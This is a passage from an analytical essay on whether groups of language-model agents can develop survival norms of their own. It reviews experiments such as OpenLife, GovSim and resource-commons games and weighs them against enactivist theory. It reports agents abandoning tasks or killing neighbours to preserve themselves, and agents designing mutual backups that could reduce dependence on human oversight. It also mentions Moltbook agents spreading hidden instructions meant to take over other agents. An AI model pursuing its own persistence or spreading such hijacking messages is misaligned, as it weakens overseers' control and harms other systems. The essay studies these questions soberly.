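The researchers also told agents to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. On a safe route, seven of the eight models complied every time, and GPT-4o-mini complied 50 per cent of the time. When the route crossed a poison zone and the prompt warned that it was deadly, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time, but they made only about half as much progress as on the safe route, perhaps because the poison killed them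 on the way. The refusals look like self-preservation, but an agent that cared only about the task would also have had no reason to set out if it expected to die before reaching the treasure.

All these effects concern individual agents. The two starving agents shared no memory, roles or work, so they formed no collective that either could have kept from dissolving. The experiments are still a warning for anyone testing a group, because its members may already have strong dispositions about their own survival.

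### Twelve weeks on a budget

The OpenLife agents, which ran on four different models, faced a similar threat for about twelve weeks, in an environment that gave them many more ways to respond. None could replenish the starting $600, so Masumori and colleagues began the $15 daily allowance on 9 May. The $5 book sale on day 85 equaled a third of one day's allowance.

The researchers blame this shortfall partly on the agents being poorly equipped for self-directed work and partly on the internet, where many services require a phone number or proof that the user is human. In the protocell model's terms, the agents may have been in the futile region, where nothing they could do would have saved them. Their failure to earn a living is therefore poor evidence about whether they sensed their decline.

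In a more informative early episode, a timer woke one agent every five minutes through the night, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The agent wrote in its logs about having to reconstruct itself from its diary each time, but it was the researchers who lengthened the interval. The agent then chose a name, sami, and rewrote its description of itself around a greeting to the next self to wake up. This was a reaction to the problem, but it did not reduce the cost. The researchers later let the agents set the interval themselves, which would be a good test if someone recorded whether each agent slept longer as its funds ran down.

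Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the preceding 15 minutes. Such messages were rare until late April, when the researchers deleted a default clause that began "You have no independent goals" and forbade self-preservation. They also reframed the agents' identity as "artificial life, living in the real world", and changed the transcript labels so that an agent read its own words under "Self" instead of "Assistant". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, and its share of the total stayed high after the allowance began, although the agents did less overall. The new wording probably explains much of the rise, which suggests that operator rules and emulated stakes mattered more than the agents' condition. But the researchers changed several things during the run, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate emergence from the effects of the reframing.

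Some of the agents' activity concerned one another's survival. After one agent trusted an unsolicited email too readily, they began to keep a trust level for each contact. When another exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs, the rest received a warning and did not have to discover the fraud for themselves. The agents recognised one another through the signed proofs of life, and they designed a mutual-backup scheme to help preserve the group's members.

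These arrangements are the closest OpenLife comes to group regulation, because information that reaches one member changes what the others do. But the dangers were to individual agents and their money, and models trained on a lot of text about online fraud would probably warn one another about it whatever the state of their group. Messages from its peers also revived a passive agent, which is closer to repairing the group itself, but nobody tested whether the others wrote because that agent had gone quiet.

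The researchers present OpenLife as a proof of concept and do not claim to have created artificial life. They added tools and processes throughout, often at the agents' request. The agents could also find out from the open internet that they were part of an artificial-life project.

Masumori and colleagues also argue that an agent's persistence can be compatible with alignment, by which they mean that the conditions for its survival fit with those of the people and systems around it. An OpenLife agent depends on a budget, online platforms, human oversight and recognition by its peers, so it has a reason to remain acceptable to those who provide them. The researchers had seen no agent try to seize resources or bypass containment, but they add that a contained project like this cannot guarantee safety.

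The opposing worry is that dependence restrains an agent only as long as the agent cannot escape it. An agent built around its own persistence also has a reason to look for money and computers that nobody can take away, and a backup scheme intended for mutual aid could still make it less dependent on human goodwill. The grid experiments partly support this worry, since a few models abandoned a task or killed a neighbour when their own energy was at stake. Evidence from six agents that humans could halt at any moment is not enough to settle the question.

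### Fishing from the same lake

Researchers can more easily study whether agents protect what their group needs when the agents share one measurable resource. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents draw on a common resource such as a fishery and talk between harvests. Most groups failed to preserve the resource. They cooperated better when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, as Gupta, Zhong and colleagues recount in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025).

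GovSim agents know what they gain from each choice, so they may preserve the lake only because doing so increases their payoff. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports runs of 120 rounds, ten times the usual length, in which the agents knew when the game would end. Using the paper's coordination method, they kept the lake at capacity until the last rounds and then emptied it. They regulated the lake very well, but they did so for the payoff. Their strategy maximises the catch, because fish left at the end are worth nothing.

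The paper also describes an early collapse in which agents that had been dividing only the sustainable half of the stock divided all of it in a single round. Watching for a gradual decline would not have given the group any warning.

Gupta and colleagues removed the explicit payoffs. Each day, their ten agents choose how hard to fish, on a scale from 0 to 1, and must infer the consequences from what happens. They can punish one another, revise their own principles, and vote on a policy for the village. The researchers give each agent a starting principle, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". A run ends when the stock collapses, a villager starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

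When the fish bred slowly, groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their principles, while groups of some larger models lasted longer if they started with altruistic principles. When the fish bred three times as fast, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while those running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds.

The policies agents proposed also changed over time. In a published example, GPT-4o agents recommended an effort of 1.0 at the start, 0.9 or lower at round 10, 0.8 or lower at round 20, and 0.6 or lower at round 30. DeepSeek-R1 agents had reached 0.6 by round 10, and by round 30 they were also calling for support for poorer villagers "to prevent any from dying". No operator rule contained these numbers, and a group correcting its own overfishing might well lower its recommendations in this way.

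However, it is hard to tell what the agents were responding to. In the formal model, each agent observes the size of the stock, but the published prompt for choosing effort mentions only the villagers' effort and payoffs. The researchers withheld the payoff formula, but the same prompt includes the sentence "When your payoff becomes negative, you die."

They also removed parts of the system to see what kept the groups alive. Groups lasted about 16 rounds on average when agents could neither vote on a policy nor learn from more successful neighbours. They lasted about 18 with learning alone and 27 with voting alone, compared with an overall average of 21. The shared policy evidently helped, but these results do not show that it tracked the state of the lake. To test that, the researchers would have had to give one group the reports from another group's lake.

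### A reserve that refills more slowly

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, came closer to the test of moving the limit. Four copies of a model act as households that generate electricity by day, need it at night and share a reserve. After using its own supply, each household is short of 2.75 kilowatt-hours, so together they need 11 from the reserve every night. The reserve refills itself by

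$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

each day, where S is the energy it holds, K is its capacity (60 when undamaged) and r is the regeneration rate. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. The researchers kept the prompt and the demand the same and changed only r.

At r = 0.733, the reserve can replace 11 kilowatt-hours a day, and groups of all three models kept it at or very near a healthy level. At r = 0.611, it can replace only 9.17, and 29 of 30 groups had effectively emptied it within 24 rounds. If we ignore wear on the reserve, the four households could have saved it by cutting their total use by only 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night, which is less than half a unit from each household's demand of 10. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish households would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds.

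The agents knew the reserve's level, condition and expected inflow, and had been warned in the prompt that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group. They still did not adjust enough when the limit moved. The GPT agents came closest, but they requested about 9.5 kilowatt-hours a night over the first 12 rounds, which was slightly too much.

The design made self-correction difficult, though. The agents could not communicate, and each round they saw only the present state, with no history to show whether the reserve was rising or falling. An adaptive system has to tell these trends apart, and the agents could do so only by working out the next step themselves. More reasoning effort reduced the Gemini groups' average shortfall below the half-full level from 45.5 to 10.2 per cent, but it did not improve the GPT and Grok groups' results.

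### Rescuing members and expelling them

When agents can see that a member is in trouble, their response depends heavily on the goal the operator has given them. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), five small models used up energy with every piece of text they generated, and the larger models used it up faster. The agents gained energy by answering exam questions, and an agent that ran out stopped until another agent donated some. No agent donated when the agents were told to maximise their own energy, but when they were told to maximise the group's total, donations made up 29 per cent of one agent's actions. Almost all the donations went to the two largest models, which ran out most often.

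In another version, Hansen and colleagues set the same low rate of energy use for every model. No model ran out of energy, and none donated, even with the group goal. This suggests that the donations depended on the models' condition as well as on the prompt, so a fixed rule to be generous would not explain them.

But the rescues did the group little good. The two largest models earned only about 45 and 36 units for every 100 they spent, so reviving them tended to lower the total that the agents were supposed to maximise. Agents sometimes gave up their own energy to rescue others, yet this did not make the group much more durable. The average numbers of rounds that each agent stayed active add up to 112 with the group goal and 109 with the selfish one, out of a possible 150. A trained habit of helping any inactive agent would produce this pattern, although such small models may simply have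 misjudged the losses.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, studied groups that could survive only by making harder choices. Five agents fish a GovSim lake for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units a round. They can write laws as short programs, which run every round once a majority approves them. A group can therefore build its own regulator, such as a law that applies only in a crisis.

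The fish left in the lake double each round, up to the lake's capacity, so a group can safely take half the capacity each round. At a capacity of 100, the safe catch is 50 units, and the five agents need 35 in total. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56 and the safe catch to 28, which is exactly enough for four agents.

In the rich lake, 75 per cent of groups with law-making finished without a starvation, compared with 52.5 per cent of groups without it, though the difference was not significant once Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, only one group in 40 with law-making avoided starvation, and no group without it did. The remedy was to expel members, and laws to expel a named member were the second most common kind of proposal across all versions, but only 1.6 per cent of them passed. Of 118 such proposals in the harshest version, 91 would have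 removed at least two members, though losing one would have been enough if the group had not already overfished.

Timing also seemed to matter. All seven groups whose first expulsion came in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with only one of the six whose first expulsion came in round 6 or later. Rehm cautions that the groups able to act early may have been healthier to begin with. Still, we would expect this pattern if the groups had a point after which they could not recover.

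To test what influenced the votes, Rehm collected 5,760 votes on a single expulsion law while varying the state of the lake, the member it would remove and a short added note. Without a note, agents accepted their own expulsion 4 per cent of the time when fish were plentiful, 8 per cent when there were just enough, and 34 per cent when there were too few. When there were too few fish, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91 per cent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The same notes made little difference when fish were plentiful. The votes therefore depended on the group's condition, but the wording of the note largely determined how agents responded to that condition.

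Agents' votes also depended on how a law appeared on the ballot, even when the danger to the group was the same. In a separate experiment, agents approved an expulsion 8.3 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 54.7 per cent when the law would remove someone only in a later round. Most voters mentioned the delayed removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. A group whose decisions closely followed its own condition would be less sensitive to how the law was presented.

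Groups that survived with a treasury rarely needed to expel anyone. When groups in the harshest version started with 100 units in reserve, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units per round for 14 rounds, 11 of 40 avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. When Rehm instead let the agents reason at greater length, 11 of 40 groups also avoided starvation, but all 11 removed members to do so. The survival rate alone therefore doesn't show how differently the groups treated their members.

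### Populations that run for weeks

The groups in these games could not replace the members they lost. The towns in *Emergence World* could do so by a vote, but Akkil and colleagues found that only the mixed town made a serious attempt. Its agents passed a proposal to add a newcomer called Lux, set up a welcome procedure and published a letter to Lux. The Claude and Gemini towns lost no members and made no proposals aimed mainly at adding any, while the Grok town died out within four days.

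Lux never appeared, but the town's records marked the proposal as implemented, so the agents may have been relying on a false report. The attempt occurred only in the town that had lost members but was still functioning, which suggests that the loss prompted it. If so, the agents were responding to the group's condition, but they did not reverse the loss, and the evidence comes from one representative run per town.

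Larger populations have developed standards that their members enforce. Najarro and colleagues describe an archive of millions of interactions over several months on Moltbook, a social network whose users are mostly AI agents. The agents formed communities and sometimes corrected one another without central coordination. Some also spread spam and messages with hidden instructions meant to take control of other agents. The corrections might protect a community, but agents that had learned how people behave on forums would make them too. An archive alone cannot show whether corrections become more frequent when a community is in danger and stop when it has recovered.

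Najarro and colleagues also discuss *Agents of Chaos*, a study of six agents with lasting memory and access to email, chat and other tools. The agents passed useful procedures to one another, but unsafe instructions and confusion about identity spread through the same channels. Closer connections can therefore help a group correct a fault, but they can also spread the fault to everyone. *TerraLingua* traced differences between runs to particular inventions and forms of organisation. It used an AI observer that interpreted the records without intervening, so the study can suggest what held a society together but does not test those explanations.

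*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports a change that looks more like dissolution. The researchers ran ten worlds, each with 50 agents that wrote their own memories, and the network of contacts shrank to lasting pairs. If the agents had depended on wider contact, such a group would have lost its organisation even though all its programs kept running. But if nothing they did required more than one partner, there may have been no larger collective in the first place. Deciding between these descriptions would require cutting the links between pairs and seeing whether anything else stopped working.

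### Results against the tests

The table compares the experiments on three questions from the tests. An entry in the last column is "partial" if the researchers withheld some information but did not replace the group's reports about its own condition.

| Experiment | Did behaviour follow the group's condition? | Did wording or goals change it? | Did anyone cut off information? |
|---|---|---|---|
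| Masumori and Ikegami | No group was at stake | Yes, in two of the three models that attacked | No |
| Masumori and colleagues | Not tested | Probably, but other things changed too | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Possibly, as policies grew stricter | Starting principles mattered less than the choice of model | Partial: some groups could not learn from their neighbours |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Not enough to save the reserve | Not tested | No |
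| Hansen and colleagues | Donations followed members' condition, with little benefit to the group | Yes, donations were rare or absent under the selfish goal | Partial: donations continued without memory of past rounds |
| Rehm | Yes in the votes, but rarely in time | Yes, very strongly | Partial: approval rose when the ballot did not name the victim |
| Akkil and colleagues | Possibly, in one depleted town | Not tested | No |

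Almost all the threats in these experiments were to energy, money or fish, which correspond to the food around the protocell. None of the researchers deliberately damaged a group's shared memory, roles or communication channels while keeping its members well supplied, and then measured whether the group repaired the damage. A group that manages a lake well might still be unable to notice that it is ceasing to function as a group.

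The existing platforms could support such a test. Akkil and colleagues designed their platform so that researchers can stage an infrastructure failure or a sudden shortage that the agents could not anticipate. The framework in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* saves each agent's complete state and examines a copy outside the running world, without disturbing the original. An experimenter could copy a whole population just before its contacts began to shrink, then damage the shared records in one copy and swap the reports about those records in another. The experimenter could then compare what the agents did next.

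A small change to the shared reserve experiment would test whether agents are sensitive to trends. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could show the agents the reserve's last five levels as plain numbers, always ending at 25 kilowatt-hours. The levels would rise to 25 in half the runs and fall to 25 in the other half. If agents asked for less only when the level had been falling, they would be distinguishing the two tendencies, as Di Paolo's definition requires.

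## Can limits set by a designer become the collective's own?

A future collective might pass every behavioural test even if people had written the limit, installed the part that guards it, or trained the models to act as though the group's survival mattered. Each origin raises a different doubt about whether the group's norms are intrinsic.

### A limit that somebody wrote

The researchers chose OpenLife's budget, so it is a written limit. Barandiaran and Egbert found that earlier computer models of survival fell into two families. In one, the modeller gives a simulated animal fixed bounds and studies how it stays within them. In the other, the limits arise from a simulated metabolism, but nothing in the model behaves in relation to them. Beer had defended fixed bounds, arguing that a researcher can take an animal's existence for granted and concentrate on its behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert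 accept this as a reasonable simplification, but a model with fixed bounds cannot show where the animal's norms come from.

They also think that norm-setting and norm-following can't be connected if the limit comes from outside. Di Paolo similarly asks for an artificial agent that is an agent for itself, not just because its designer says so. A program that deletes every agent when a counter reaches zero doesn't meet this demand, because nothing in the group's own workings makes zero more dangerous than ten.

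A limit written by a designer can endanger a collective that has intrinsic norms, but it can't supply those norms. Consider a farmer who shoots any fox that crosses a fence. The farmer decided where to put the fence, but a bullet kills a fox because of how the fox's body works. Staying behind the fence is therefore good for the fox by a norm that the fence did not create. Similarly, deletion can threaten a group of agents that already maintains an organisation of its own, whoever chose the limit that triggers it. If the group has no such organisation, deletion only stops some programs.

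Organisational theories of norms make a similar distinction. Cuciniello explains that an organism's goals include only the conditions that its own parts maintain for one another. The organism needs prey and shelter, but they are not among its goals because it doesn't produce them. A nest is a borderline case because the bird builds it and it protects the bird. The operator's counter resembles the prey, while a shared record that the agents maintain is more like the nest.

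### A regulator that somebody installed

A dialysis machine and a transplanted kidney both clean a patient's blood, and people put both of them in place, but only the kidney becomes part of the organisation it helps to preserve. It lives on the blood it cleans, and the patient's body renews its tissue, although the patient has to take drugs to stop the immune system attacking it. The machine runs on mains electricity, and technicians repair it.

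A program that restarts agents whenever fewer than five are running is like the dialysis machine, because it would keep checking an empty server after the group had gone. An auditing role that an operator created on the first day could become more like the kidney if the agents came to choose who fills it, teach the replacements and correct the auditor's mistakes. The role would then disappear without the agents, just as an organism's regulators depend on the organism. This condition concerns what keeps a regulator in place, so a regulator that was installed from outside can still meet it.

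### A disposition that somebody trained

Trained dispositions are harder to assess. Anagnou and Salge compare the emulated stakes of language models with the stakes that people inherit. Both exist before any particular interaction begins, and a person doesn't choose to mind being left out of a group. But evolution arguably favoured human stakes because they helped people live among others who could reward and punish them, and parents and peers continue to reinforce them. A model copies the resulting behaviour from text, so it may conform to a group even when it has nothing at stake.

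Anagnou and Salge also compare a model's training with a dog's. Someone who trains a dog to sit with treats relies on the dog's existing interest in food, but developers who reward a model's answers have to supply the interest as well as the reward.

A collective also does nothing to maintain its members' dispositions. Habits sustain themselves through use, but Barandiaran and Almendros note that once training is over, what a model processes leaves no trace inside it. Its tendency to look after shared records would be just as strong if its group had none. The group can use this tendency, but the tendency is not yet one of the group's norms.

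Limits set by a designer could become the collective's own if groups trained their own models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which considers whether language models could count as alive, describes a first step toward models that produce their own components. If a group regularly retrained its members on its own records, and their tendency to protect the group weakened whenever the retraining stopped, the tendency would depend on the group's activity. Each model has a boundary because it is a file on a computer, but it still wouldn't build that boundary the way a cell builds its membrane.

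### Do language models have anything at stake?

Critics who deny that language models have needs would reject all three origins. Anagnou and Salge, citing a 2026 working paper by Benthall and Salge, write that the models are "not creatures of need". They do not metabolise, their existence is not precarious, and they have no stake in continuing.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar conclusion by asking whether the system would be the text passing through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware. None of these produces itself, and the hardware works the same way whatever the program is computing. Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that ChatGPT lacked norms of its own because it could often find its mistakes when asked but did not notice them otherwise. This evidence is dated, since models that reason at length now often correct themselves unprompted. But the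 standard they use may still come from training, so their self-correction does not refute the conclusion.

Developers try to turn models into agents by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other agents. Barandiaran and Almendros think these additions can make a system originate more of its own activity, but don't enable it to produce itself or set its own norms. They compare a bare model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Leonard's body would keep him alive if he lost his notes, but a group of models whose only continuity is its shared record would end if it lost that record. Such a group may therefore be precarious even if no model in it is.

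Theories differ on whether this kind of precariousness is enough. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a strong form of enactivism that ties autonomy to metabolism, and a softer form that allows synthetic systems to maintain themselves in other ways. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) goes further and treats precariousness as a condition that engineers can build and inspect. It defines a precarious artefact as one that regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity. The paper also requires a body and participation in language, and it classes one existing family of language agents as having neither a body nor precariousness.

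This definition makes precariousness easier to check, but it leaves open whose norm the artefact follows. An agent that spent less as its budget ran down would be regulating its capacity to continue, so it would probably count as precarious even if an operator had invented the budget.

### Organisms did not choose their regulators either

The best reply to these doubts comes from the theorists who object to imposed limits. Barandiaran and Egbert judge an organism by its present organisation. They reject evolutionary theories of norms, which they trace to an analogy between natural selection and a designer. If a history of selection cannot give an organism its norms, then being designed does not by itself prevent a collective from having norms. Similarly, a working bacterium that a chemist assembled molecule by molecule would have the same needs as one that had grown naturally.

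Cuciniello traces the opposing intuition to Kant, for whom an artefact's purpose lies in its maker's idea of the whole. Organisational theorists look instead at how the parts produce and maintain one another, and they disregard plans for the future. Cuciniello cites work by Bich and Skillings in which a tadpole's goal is to stay viable at its present stage, not to become a frog. By this reasoning, an operator's original design and plans for next year are irrelevant to whether a collective has norms today.

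The analogy with evolution is weaker when the operator is still present. Natural selection shaped a bacterium's ancestors but doesn't change the limits of a living cell, whereas an operator can edit a collective while it is running. Judging a system by its present organisation is a reason to disregard designers who have left, but not an operator who still adjusts it.

Still, the power to interfere does not make every norm the operator's. Aspirin lowers the temperature that a feverish body tries to maintain, but the norms remain the patient's, not those of whoever supplied the tablet. What a reset can change matters more. In the original shared-record example, upkeep takes at least eight agents. Suppose an operator changes the official minimum in the prompt to five. With 60 entries in the record, five agents restore about 3.5 a day while six go stale, so the record still shrinks. To change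 the real limit, the operator has to change something the record depends on, such as how quickly entries go stale.

With the deletion counter, by contrast, the operator can edit the program to delete the agents at minus 100 instead of zero, which moves the limit at once and changes nothing else about the group. An experimenter can therefore test a limit by changing only a stored number and checking whether the point of failure moves too. If it does, the operator's rule sets the limit; if not, the limit depends on how the group works.

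An operator can also help so much that the group's own regulation makes no difference. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a nurse's care may serve a patient's norms without being the patient's action. Likewise, if staff restore the shared record from a backup every night, the record survives whatever the agents do during the day. The group may still have a limit of its own, but the staff are keeping it away from that limit. To find out whether the group could stay away from the limit by itself, the staff would have to stop the restorations long enough for the record to decline.

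### Four cases

Three views of what makes a norm intrinsic give different verdicts on the following cases.

| Case | Metabolism is necessary | Mutual dependence is enough | Engineered self-regulation is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counter deletes the agents at zero | No | No | Possibly, if the agents regulate the count |
| A fixed rule guards a limit that arises from the group's workings | No | The limit is intrinsic, but the rule is not | Possibly, if the rule counts as part of the group |
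| The group retunes its regulator when it fails | No | Yes, if failure means harm to the group's organisation and the group maintains the regulator | Yes |
| The regulator persists only because the group it protects persists | No | Yes, if the group also needs the regulator | Yes |

The deletion counter is the easiest case to judge. Even if agents managed the count perfectly, the counter would still be only a hazard, like the farmer's fence.

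Suppose a fixed rule in the operator's program assigns nine agents to upkeep, or all twelve whenever the record falls below 25 entries. The level below which even twelve agents can't rebuild the record depends on how the group works, so Barandiaran and Egbert could accept it as an intrinsic limit. The rule helps keep the record above that limit without detecting where it is. Being fixed doesn't by itself disqualify the rule, since *E. coli* also relies on fixed receptors. But the bacterium builds its receptors, whereas the operator supplies the rule, which would remain in the code even if the group dissolved.

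The same rule shows why a group might adjust its regulator. When 12 per cent of entries go stale each day, the rule keeps the record near 25, which leaves little margin. Suppose the agents notice this and raise the threshold to 35. If staleness later reaches 14 per cent, the new threshold will preserve the record, whereas the old one would have triggered action too late. The agents have corrected how they regulate the record as well as the record itself, which Di Paolo would count as a recursive form of adaptivity.

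A group might also change the limit itself. Barandiaran and Egbert cite Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli's simulated protocell, which produces peptides that change the elasticity of its membrane and therefore the concentration at which it bursts. Agents could do something similar by writing entries that stay useful for longer, so that the record needs less upkeep.

But retuning a norm is not enough to make it intrinsic. Some thermostats adjust their own schedules, but the standard is still the comfort of the people in the house. If the agents raised the threshold because a score from the operator had dropped, they would be serving the operator's standard more flexibly. The standard would come from the group's organisation if they raised it because missing entries were disrupting their work. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by keeping the score high while the record deteriorated and checking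 whether the agents still raised the threshold.

A regulator that depends on its group could be an audit that the agents invented and described only in their shared record, not in any prompt or program. New members learn about it from the record, which keeps the audit going, and the audit in turn keeps the record usable. People wrote the software in which this began, but that no longer matters much because the operator does nothing to keep the audit in place.

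But it is not enough for a part to persist only while the group does. A tapeworm dies with its host, but the host doesn't need it. Mutual dependence doesn't guarantee regulation either, since two parts may sustain each other without either responding when the other declines. The audit would still have to respond to the record's condition.

To test the dependence, an experimenter could replace every member with a fresh copy of the same model and leave the record unchanged. If the new members took up the audit, it would have outlasted the agents that invented it. In a second copy of the group, the experimenter could also replace every member but delete the description of the audit from the record. If the new members still carried out the same audit, they probably learned it in training. If they did not, the audit depended on what the group had preserved.

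Critics who require metabolism would still object that the group does not make the models that do its work, much as Mingers objects about human groups. Organisational theorists could reply that every organism relies on things it doesn't make, such as oxygen. But a model seems more like an enzyme, because it carries out the processes that hold the group together. A better reply would follow Luhmann and treat messages and records as the group's components, and the models as part of its surroundings. Anyone who rejects this view has good reason to deny that even the self-sustaining audit gives the group an intrinsic norm.

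### Should a group with its own norms survive?

The bacterium that causes tuberculosis has an intrinsic norm of survival, and antibiotics are bad for it by that norm. A doctor can understand this and still be right to prescribe them, because the patient's life matters more.

A group of agents that ran frauds might maintain itself by its own norms. Shutting it down would be bad by those norms, but showing that the shutdown was wrong would require a further reason, such as that the group could suffer or that people depended on its work. A group whose norms all came from its operator could still be well worth preserving if it kept a hospital's records in order.
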